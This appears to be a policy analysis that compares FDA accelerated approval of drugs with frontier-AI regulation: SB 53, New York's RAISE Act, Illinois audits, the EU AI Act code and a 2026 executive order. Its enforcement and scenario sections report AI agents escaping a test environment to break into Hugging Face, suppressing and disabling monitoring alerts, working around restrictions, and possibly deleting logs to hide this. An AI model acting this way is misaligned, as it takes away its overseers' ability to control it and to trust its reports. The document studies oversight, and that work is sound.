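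Compliance seems to have improved since the reforms. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, a May 2026 conference paper, Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 requirements overdue as of January. The median delay was about 4.6 months, although seven were more than a year late and one was nearly five years late. They also estimated how many Americans were eligible for each drug, excluding products for infectious diseases. The estimates ranged from about 334 people with a rare soft-tissue cancer to as many as 36,500 with one type of lung cancer. The number who actually took each drug may be much lower.

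*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a white paper from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses the value of medicines, also reports progress. The FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since. The average time from accelerated to full approval of a cancer drug fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024, and the time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. Some of this apparent speed-up may not be real, because the slowest of the recent drugs have not yet been fully approved or withdrawn. The trend also began before the 2022 law, so the law cannot be the only cause.

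A confirmatory trial can meet its deadline and still leave the main question open. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that for 23 of 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure, so the companies were confirming one substitute measure with another. An AI developer could similarly respond to doubts about a benchmark with a second benchmark, so the condition should require evidence from use.

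### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes its history. In the first trial, women who took the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to test whether their babies were healthier or more likely to survive, and it did not show that they were. The FDA considered the reduction in early births reasonably likely to predict healthier babies, and approved the drug on condition that the company ran a second trial to check.

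The second trial enrolled nearly four times as many women. It found no significant improvement in the babies' health and did not reproduce the reduction in premature births.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena |
| By early 2019 | The confirmatory trial fails |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company requests a hearing |
| August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing |
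| October 2022 | The hearing takes place |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval |

Procedure took up much of the last 30 months. The company asked for more time to submit its evidence. The acting head of the FDA had worked on the case earlier and stepped aside, so another official had to take over. Witten, who presided over the hearing, then spent more than a year settling disputes over documents, drafting questions and assembling a committee with the right expertise. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* notes that the withdrawal took more than four times as long as the 207-day review that had led to approval.

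The company, Covis, argued that the second trial had studied the wrong women, not that it had confirmed the benefit. Most of the women lived outside the United States, and Covis said they were at lower risk than those in the first trial. The FDA's drug centre looked for a benefit in higher-risk groups and found none. The advisory committee voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified the benefit to babies, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show the drug to be effective at preventing premature births.

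When the FDA finally acted, Covis asked it to delay the withdrawal so that patients could complete their courses and the company could use up its stock. RAPS reported that the agency refused. According to Fortune (2023), the withdrawal was the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. The agency had overruled the maker of Avastin in 2011, but only over the drug's use in breast cancer.

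The new procedure would probably have shortened the dispute. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only three contested withdrawals in the programme's history. Avastin's took 11 months and Makena's took 30 under the old rules, while Pepaxto's took seven under the new ones. One case under the new rules is weak evidence, and faster hearings would have cut at most two and a half years from Makena's 12 years on sale. Earlier enrolment would have helped much more, because the company took about eight years to get a result from the trial. The FDA then took another year and a half to propose withdrawal.

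### Why deadlines slip

The most obvious reason for the delays is money. A company with an accelerated approval can sell the drug before the trial ends, and it may lose the product if the result is bad. The Inspector General estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on 18 drugs whose trials had missed their original dates. Some of those drugs may work very well, so the money was not necessarily all wasted. But a company earning that much loses little by recruiting slowly, even if nobody there intends to stall.

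Manufacturers told ICER that the vast majority of companies act in good faith. Some delays have innocent causes. Medical Economics reports that the Inspector General found delays were common when the standard treatment changed, which can make the planned comparison obsolete, or when another company bought the drug. Small companies may also need the early revenue to pay for the trial, so banning all sales until the trial finished could prevent it from happening.

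Approval makes recruitment harder because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. In 2009, for example, the FDA approved Folotyn, a treatment for a rare lymphoma, without a confirmatory trial under way. Doctors began using it as standard care, which made enrolment increasingly difficult, and the drug later changed owners. The replacement trial should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

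Starting trials before approval seems to help companies meet their deadlines. In a study that MedPath summarises, 37% of trials already under way at approval missed their deadlines, compared with 61% of those that began afterwards. Companies that start early may be better organised, so requiring an early start might not produce the whole difference.

The regulator also has reasons to hesitate, because withdrawing a drug means telling patients with few alternatives that they can no longer have it and admitting that the original approval did not work out. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers approvals from 1992 to 2018 for diseases other than cancer. Confirmatory trials failed to show a benefit for eight uses. The FDA fully approved three of them after other trials succeeded. Only one lost its approval because of the failed trial,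 more than 11 years after the FDA had granted it.

The FDA went further with Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and relaxed the terms of approval after the drug's confirmatory trial missed its main target. According to *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (Anbil, 2026), a consultant's account, the agency first approved the drug in June 2023 for boys aged four and five. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. In June 2024, against the advice of three review teams and two senior officials, the FDA gave the drug full approval for patients who could walk and extended accelerated approval to those who could not.

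In 2025, after two patients who could not walk died of liver failure, the FDA abruptly asked the company to stop shipments, without using the withdrawal procedure. Parents protested, and the agency restored access for patients who could walk. It later removed the approval for the others. Something similar happened to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when officials with no agreed response to a jailbreak effectively shut down the whole service. A regulator that has not enforced the ordinary conditions may have only an emergency measure left when something goes wrong.

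Conditional approval can also be easy to avoid. Most cancer approvals for adults over the past two decades were ordinary approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate evidence, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. If an AI regulator offered both a conditional and an unconditional route for the same evidence, developers would prefer the unconditional one.

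### What patients gained from early access

Patients with fatal diseases may die before a long trial ends. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that accelerated approval of cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average. The programme also brought early HIV drugs to patients sooner, as well as Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck estimates that patients got its cancer drug Keytruda about three years sooner than under the ordinary process.

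On this view, some failures are to be expected. If every drug with accelerated approval turned out to work, the FDA would probably be demanding too much evidence at the start. Critics should instead judge the programme by how quickly it removes drugs that fail. Half of all accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021 have become full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years.

The defence is persuasive for the programme as a whole, but it does not justify late trials. Patients would have had the same early access to Makena if its trial had finished in four years. The failures also harm patients. According to another estimate in the ICER paper, 17% of Medicare patients who took a cancer drug with accelerated approval took one that later lost that approval. The sickle-cell drug Oxbryta came off the market in 2024 after patients taking it had more of the painful crises it was supposed to prevent.

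The defence is also weaker for most AI products. Congress limited accelerated approval to serious diseases, and the FDA must consider whether patients have other treatments. The patient who takes the risk is usually the one who hopes to benefit. A company that deploys an AI agent may get the benefit while its customers or strangers bear the risk, and it can often use an older model instead. The case for early release is stronger where the need is comparable, such as when defenders of a hospital network want a model that can find flaws before attackers do.

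The missing evidence also differs in kind. With accelerated approval, the main doubt is whether the drug works. The surrogate predicts benefit but provides little information about rare side effects. For an AI agent, the main doubt is usually about harm, so Tavneos is a closer comparison than Makena. A regulator might accept a year's delay in proving that a product is useful but not in finding out whether it is dangerous.

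### When the product changes after approval

Carpenter and Ezell, who have doubts about an FDA for AI, stress that a drug's molecule stays the same throughout its trial. An AI model may be replaced before a study of it ends. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and version 5.2 in November. If Anthropic had owed a confirmatory study of Fable 5 within the 3.5 years typical for a drug, the result would have arrived long after most customers had switched to something else. The developer could also avoid a bad result by retiring the model before the study ended.

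One remedy is to set the deadline by number of tasks. The developer of the hypothetical agent might have to review 30,000 real tasks, and the agent would not be allowed to perform more than 100,000 until an auditor had accepted the results. Sales under accelerated approval continue until the regulator acts, but this cap would stop growth until the developer acted, so slow work would cost the developer money. The cap would also limit how many customers come to depend on the agent before the evidence is in, which would make it easier for the regulator to say no. If the developer replaces the agent before the review is complete, the duty should pass to the next version.

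In some respects, confirmation should be easier for AI than for medicine. Every task customers give the agent can add to the evidence, subject to the privacy terms in their contracts, so they do not have to volunteer for a trial. The developer can randomly assign tasks to the new or old version and compare the results within days. It can also almost immediately withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

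Requiring a new approval for every update might lead developers to put off useful corrections, including safety fixes, but requiring none could let the approved product gradually turn into a different one. The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for signs of disease in scans. The 2022 law that reformed accelerated approval also gave the FDA a way to handle updates to these devices, called the predetermined change control plan.

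A manufacturer submits this three-part plan with the device. The first part lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make, such as retraining the software on scans from a new type of machine. The second describes how it will make and test each change, including the data it will use, how it will retrain the software, the performance the new version must reach, and how it will tell users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed method and the new version passes the tests. A change outside the plan may need a fresh review.

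For the hypothetical agent, with invented requirements, a plan might look like this.

| Change | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Retrain the agent on more tasks of the kinds it already performs | Complete 30,000 test tasks without a workaround, then notify the regulator |
| Update the monitor | Show that it finds at least 80% of planted workarounds and measure its false-flag rate again |
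| Add a safeguard or tighten an existing one | Release it at once and report the test results within seven days |
| Give the agent a new tool, such as email | Apply for a new review |
| Replace the underlying model | Apply for a new review and return to the first usage cap |
| Offer the agent to a new kind of customer | Apply for a new review, with a separate cap for those customers |

The main advantage is that the developer can improve its product quickly, using a test that it and the regulator agreed on before either knew the result. The plan also specifies which changes make a new product, a question that would otherwise come up during a dispute.

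The method suits medical devices because most have a narrow purpose. A program that looks for tumours has a stated use, and doctors can eventually establish whether it was right. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and retraining it for one can change how it behaves in others, in ways the developer may not be able to predict well enough to list. Regulators would therefore do better to approve a plan for a particular product, such as an agent that handles accounts with a fixed set of tools, than for the model underneath it. Even then, the plan would cover only routine updates. If the underlying model were replaced every few months, each replacement would need a new review, and the regulator would need enough staff to keep up.

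## Reporting duties and penalties in force

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model, so regulators have no approval to withdraw when evidence arrives late or is unfavorable. Developers' current duties mostly concern information. They must publish how they manage severe risks, follow what they published, and report certain incidents. As of December 2026, two such laws are in force. California's took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's duties for advanced models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

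### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

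The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, the protections it applies when a model reaches them, and its use of outside assessors. The developer chooses the thresholds. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

Once the framework is public, the developer must comply with it. If a developer commits in its framework to a new round of testing within 30 days of a serious jailbreak but takes 60, California's Attorney General could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million, even though no law set the 30-day deadline. This duty to comply is the most important part of the law, and the FRONTIER Act would impose it nationally.

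The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the model's release. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

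Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk

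The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Only the last of the four covers an event that has not yet caused harm. The theft of a leading model's weights would not by itself be reportable. This gap is strange, because the authorities could help most before anyone used the stolen copy.

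Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including use before release, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public disclosure, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised overview of incidents each year.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A court could impose the maximum for each violation, so repeated breaches would cost more, but only the Attorney General can bring a case. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has to report incidents but faces no penalty under this clause if it doesn't.

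A developer can also change the commitments in its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The wording appears to let a change take effect before it is published, which would make the rule weaker than Anthropic's voluntary commitment to publish each new version of its policy in advance.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of California's definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying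 its determination.

New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only one that "describes how" the developer approaches it. The difference would help a court decide whether a framework containing only generalities complied.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, so the requirement has little to do with safety, though it resembles a licence. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and its power to write rules is more useful than the filing requirement. The office may also consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency.

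Illinois has the strictest verification requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the state's law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, noting any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the report and a redacted copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties take effect a year after the rest of the law.

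| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to people | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
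| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement at first, but dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois audits are limited because they check companies against standards the companies wrote themselves, so a developer could pass by meeting very weak standards.

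### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

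Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and other developers have to show compliance some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta declined. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

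The developer must give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model. The office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer is acting in good faith and files an interim version. The report describes the model and how its developer intends it to behave, the tests and their results, the protections, and any reports from outside evaluators. It must also justify the decision to release, including the safety margin, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

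This last requirement comes closest in current law to turning a test finding into a condition. The developer must state in advance what would prove it wrong, much as in a safety case with performance indicators. But the code doesn't require the developer to express those conditions as numbers. "A material increase in circumvention of restrictions" might satisfy it, even though people could later disagree about whether such an increase had occurred.

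After release, the developer must monitor the model for evidence that its risks have become unacceptable or that its report is out of date. Monitoring covers the model's capabilities and tendencies, the tools and access it has, and its effects. The code suggests methods such as user feedback, bug bounties and privacy-preserving analysis of logs, but does not set a sample size or schedule. The developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed.

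The developer must repeat its full risk assessment and update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The code gives these examples:

- one of the conditions that the developer listed has come about
- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, for instance through further training
- people are using the model in materially different ways or building it into different products
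- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- new evidence shows that the earlier tests were a poor guide to real use, or that the assessment was materially inaccurate

If the developer plans the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish, and must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it. For its most capable models, the developer must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The American state laws have no equivalent to the near-miss clause.

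Serious incidents have firmer deadlines, which depend on the harm and start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
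| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Under the EU code, the developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must report a theft of model weights even if no one is injured. The code allows ten days to report after a death, while California and New York allow only 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger.

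Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had much stronger powers than any American state. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or require the developer to withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The fines are for breaches of the Act, so to fine a developer for missing a commitment in the code, the Commission would have to show that the developer had also breached one of the Act's duties.

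These powers apply only within a regulator's jurisdiction, so a developer can avoid them by not releasing a model there. The research centre GovAI (2026) notes that companies have sometimes delayed new models in the EU and Britain, or not released them there at all. Delays can have many causes, but a regulator that depends on market access loses influence over models that developers keep out of its market.

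### Executive Order 14409

American federal policy provides for early access to models instead of imposing binding duties. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5. The executive order directs officials to develop a classified method for measuring models' cyber abilities and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

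Developers may then let the government test a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no minimum. The government's head start on the public also depends on how long the partners have the model. Partners had Claude Mythos Preview for two months before the public release of Fable 5. With a partner period that long, officials who used the full 30 days would see a model about three months before the public. If partners had it for only a day, the government's tests would be nearly the only outside check before public release.

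Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the executive order, by its own terms, does not authorize a mandatory licensing or preclearance scheme. A developer that declines to take part breaks no law. TechTarget questions how voluntary participation will be for companies that want government contracts, and the Fable 5 order gave other developers a further reason to cooperate. Officials were supposed to design the arrangement by 1 August, but the White House had not published it by October, so developers had no public terms to accept or refuse. The executive order also does not specify what should happen if the government's tests go badly.

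### A failure rate ten times higher than reported

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical agent stated before release that the agent works around a restriction about once in 10,000 tasks, or 100 times a day. Monitoring now shows that it does so once in 1,000 tasks, or 1,000 times a day. Reviewers have confirmed the figure, and nobody has been harmed. The developer is large, its model exceeds both computing thresholds, and it has signed the EU code.

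In California, the developer probably does not have to tell anyone, for much the same reason as under the FRONTIER Act. With no harm done, only the clause on deception could apply, for example if the agent deleted log entries to hide what it had done. Opening a forbidden folder without hiding it does not count as deception, however often the agent does it.

The developer's framework might still create a duty. If it commits the developer to notifying someone when a rate exceeds the reported one by a stated factor, the developer would violate it by staying silent. A commitment only to "monitor and respond as appropriate" could be met by discussing the matter internally. The original figure was not a false statement if the developer had good reason to believe it. Repeating it in next month's sales material would be riskier, if a court agreed that the rate concerns catastrophic risk.

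The state might also find out in two other ways. If employees use the agent inside the company, and the developer reassesses the catastrophic risk of that use, the next summary to the Office of Emergency Services should reflect the result, perhaps three months later. An employee who works on such risks could also go to the Attorney General. The law would protect them if they had reasonable cause to believe that the agent posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but a thousand harmless workarounds a day may not meet that standard.

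The outcome is different under European law. The agent's tendency to ignore restrictions is relevant to loss of control, one of the four risks in the code, and a tenfold error suggests that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. The developer would then have to reassess the risk, update its model report and send it to the AI Office. If the new assessment showed that the risk was unacceptable, the developer would have to reduce it, by restricting or withdrawing the agent if necessary. The developer would not have to file a serious-incident report, because nothing serious has happened yet.

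The developer's one plausible defense is that its case for release never depended on the rate, perhaps because the agent has no access to anything dangerous, so the increase doesn't undermine the case. That may be true, but the argument would be much harder to make if the model report had listed "more than one workaround in 2,000 tasks" among the conditions that would invalidate the case.

So the AI Office would probably learn of the problem, but it is uncertain when. If the developer took six weeks to complete its new assessment, the agent would bypass about 42,000 more restrictions in that time. Customers and the public might hear nothing, because the code requires the developer to publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

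### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, a nongovernmental watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed (Fortune, 2026). This was the first public accusation under the law to draw wide attention.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older and more general than SB 53.

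The limits of SB 53 may help explain this choice. The attack was one of the most serious AI incidents on record, but it fits the law poorly. It injured nobody, and $1 billion in damage would be hard to show. The clause on deception could apply, since the agents got past controls that OpenAI had set up to isolate them. But lawyers could dispute whether that was deception, whether it showed a higher risk of catastrophe, and whether a cybersecurity evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior".

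The reporting duty seems to fit a different episode better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's observation that OpenAI had discovered agents in internal use that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did so by deception and materially raised catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days to report it. These reports are confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

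The suit asks the court to fine each of two OpenAI entities $2,500 per violation, make them give up profits from the alleged practices, and order them to change those practices. One of its main claims is that OpenAI misled the public. The complaint alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted each of the other 53 or more incidents as one violation by each entity, the fines would total about $265,000. A court might count violations quite differently. Orders to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

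OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, cited the technical and independent reports the company has published since July, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems, but it is a better reason to investigate Anthropic too than to leave OpenAI alone.

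The Commission may do both. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report in October that the AI Office was looking into the two companies. By 6 December the Commission was assessing their replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported. The Commission has not yet announced a fine or a restriction under its new powers.

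Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. It does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market. Some argue that this exemption covers agents that escape during an evaluation, because the escape is part of a test, even if the test went wrong. The exemption is useful because developers need to try out dangerous behaviour to find it, and might test less if each test exposed them to a fine.

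The same provision excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that exclusion does not apply when a developer meant to keep its agents in a sealed environment, even if they reached Hugging Face's servers. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on the market at the time of the test, since the exemption covers only the period before. It can also point out that the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if nothing before release counted.

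The exemption therefore looks strongest for an unreleased model in a test that its developer reasonably believed was sealed, and weak for a model that customers were already using. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption covers such sealed tests, the EU will have detailed rules for released models but little authority over the internal tests in which the worst known incidents have happened. California's general laws have no such exemption, another reason the older statutes may prove more useful than the new ones.

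### Whether disclosure is enough

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), makes a careful case for California's approach. Governments that make rules before they have enough evidence may lock in bad policy, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence, which public bodies can use to check the companies' claims and write better rules. Several of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

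A narrow law also has practical advantages. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* suggests that SB 53 could be a model for other states, which might otherwise each define "frontier developer" differently and leave companies with a dozen sets of rules. New York and Illinois have kept California's main definitions. But Reason also warns that the reports could become routine filings, and says the law's value depends on what they reveal. Nobody outside government can judge that yet, because the first public overview is not due until January 2027.

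Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to find out whether developers comply, and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The OpenAI case supports this. The company gave the figure of more than 80 incidents in its answers to investigators rather than in an ordinary filing, and did so only after a very public attack on Hugging Face and Bonta's announcement of an investigation. Disclosure still helped, because the state could compare OpenAI's published count of 27 with the real one.

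The objection that companies will set themselves easy standards is harder to answer. A developer that promises to restrict its agent after five confirmed workarounds in 100,000 tasks can lose in court if a sixth occurs and it hasn't done so, while one that promises only "appropriate" action is very unlikely to lose. The companies that write the most checkable conditions therefore take on the most legal risk. The penalties alone are probably too small to affect the wording much, but a finding that a company broke its safety framework could also hurt it with customers and in other lawsuits.

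Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say the state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. Their position is persuasive if the state acts on it. Disclosure can show legislators what to regulate, but the tenfold rise in failures shows that a finding published before release can stop being true while the developer still complies fully with SB 53.

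New York could close that gap without a new statute. Its office could use its rule-making power to require large developers to file a failure rate for each serious behaviour they tested, and to report within 72 hours when monitoring confirms a rate more than five times the one they filed. Developers would still choose what to promise about thresholds and pauses. Companies would probably challenge a rule that went much further, since the law gives the office power over reporting and publication but not the power to decide how many failures are too many.
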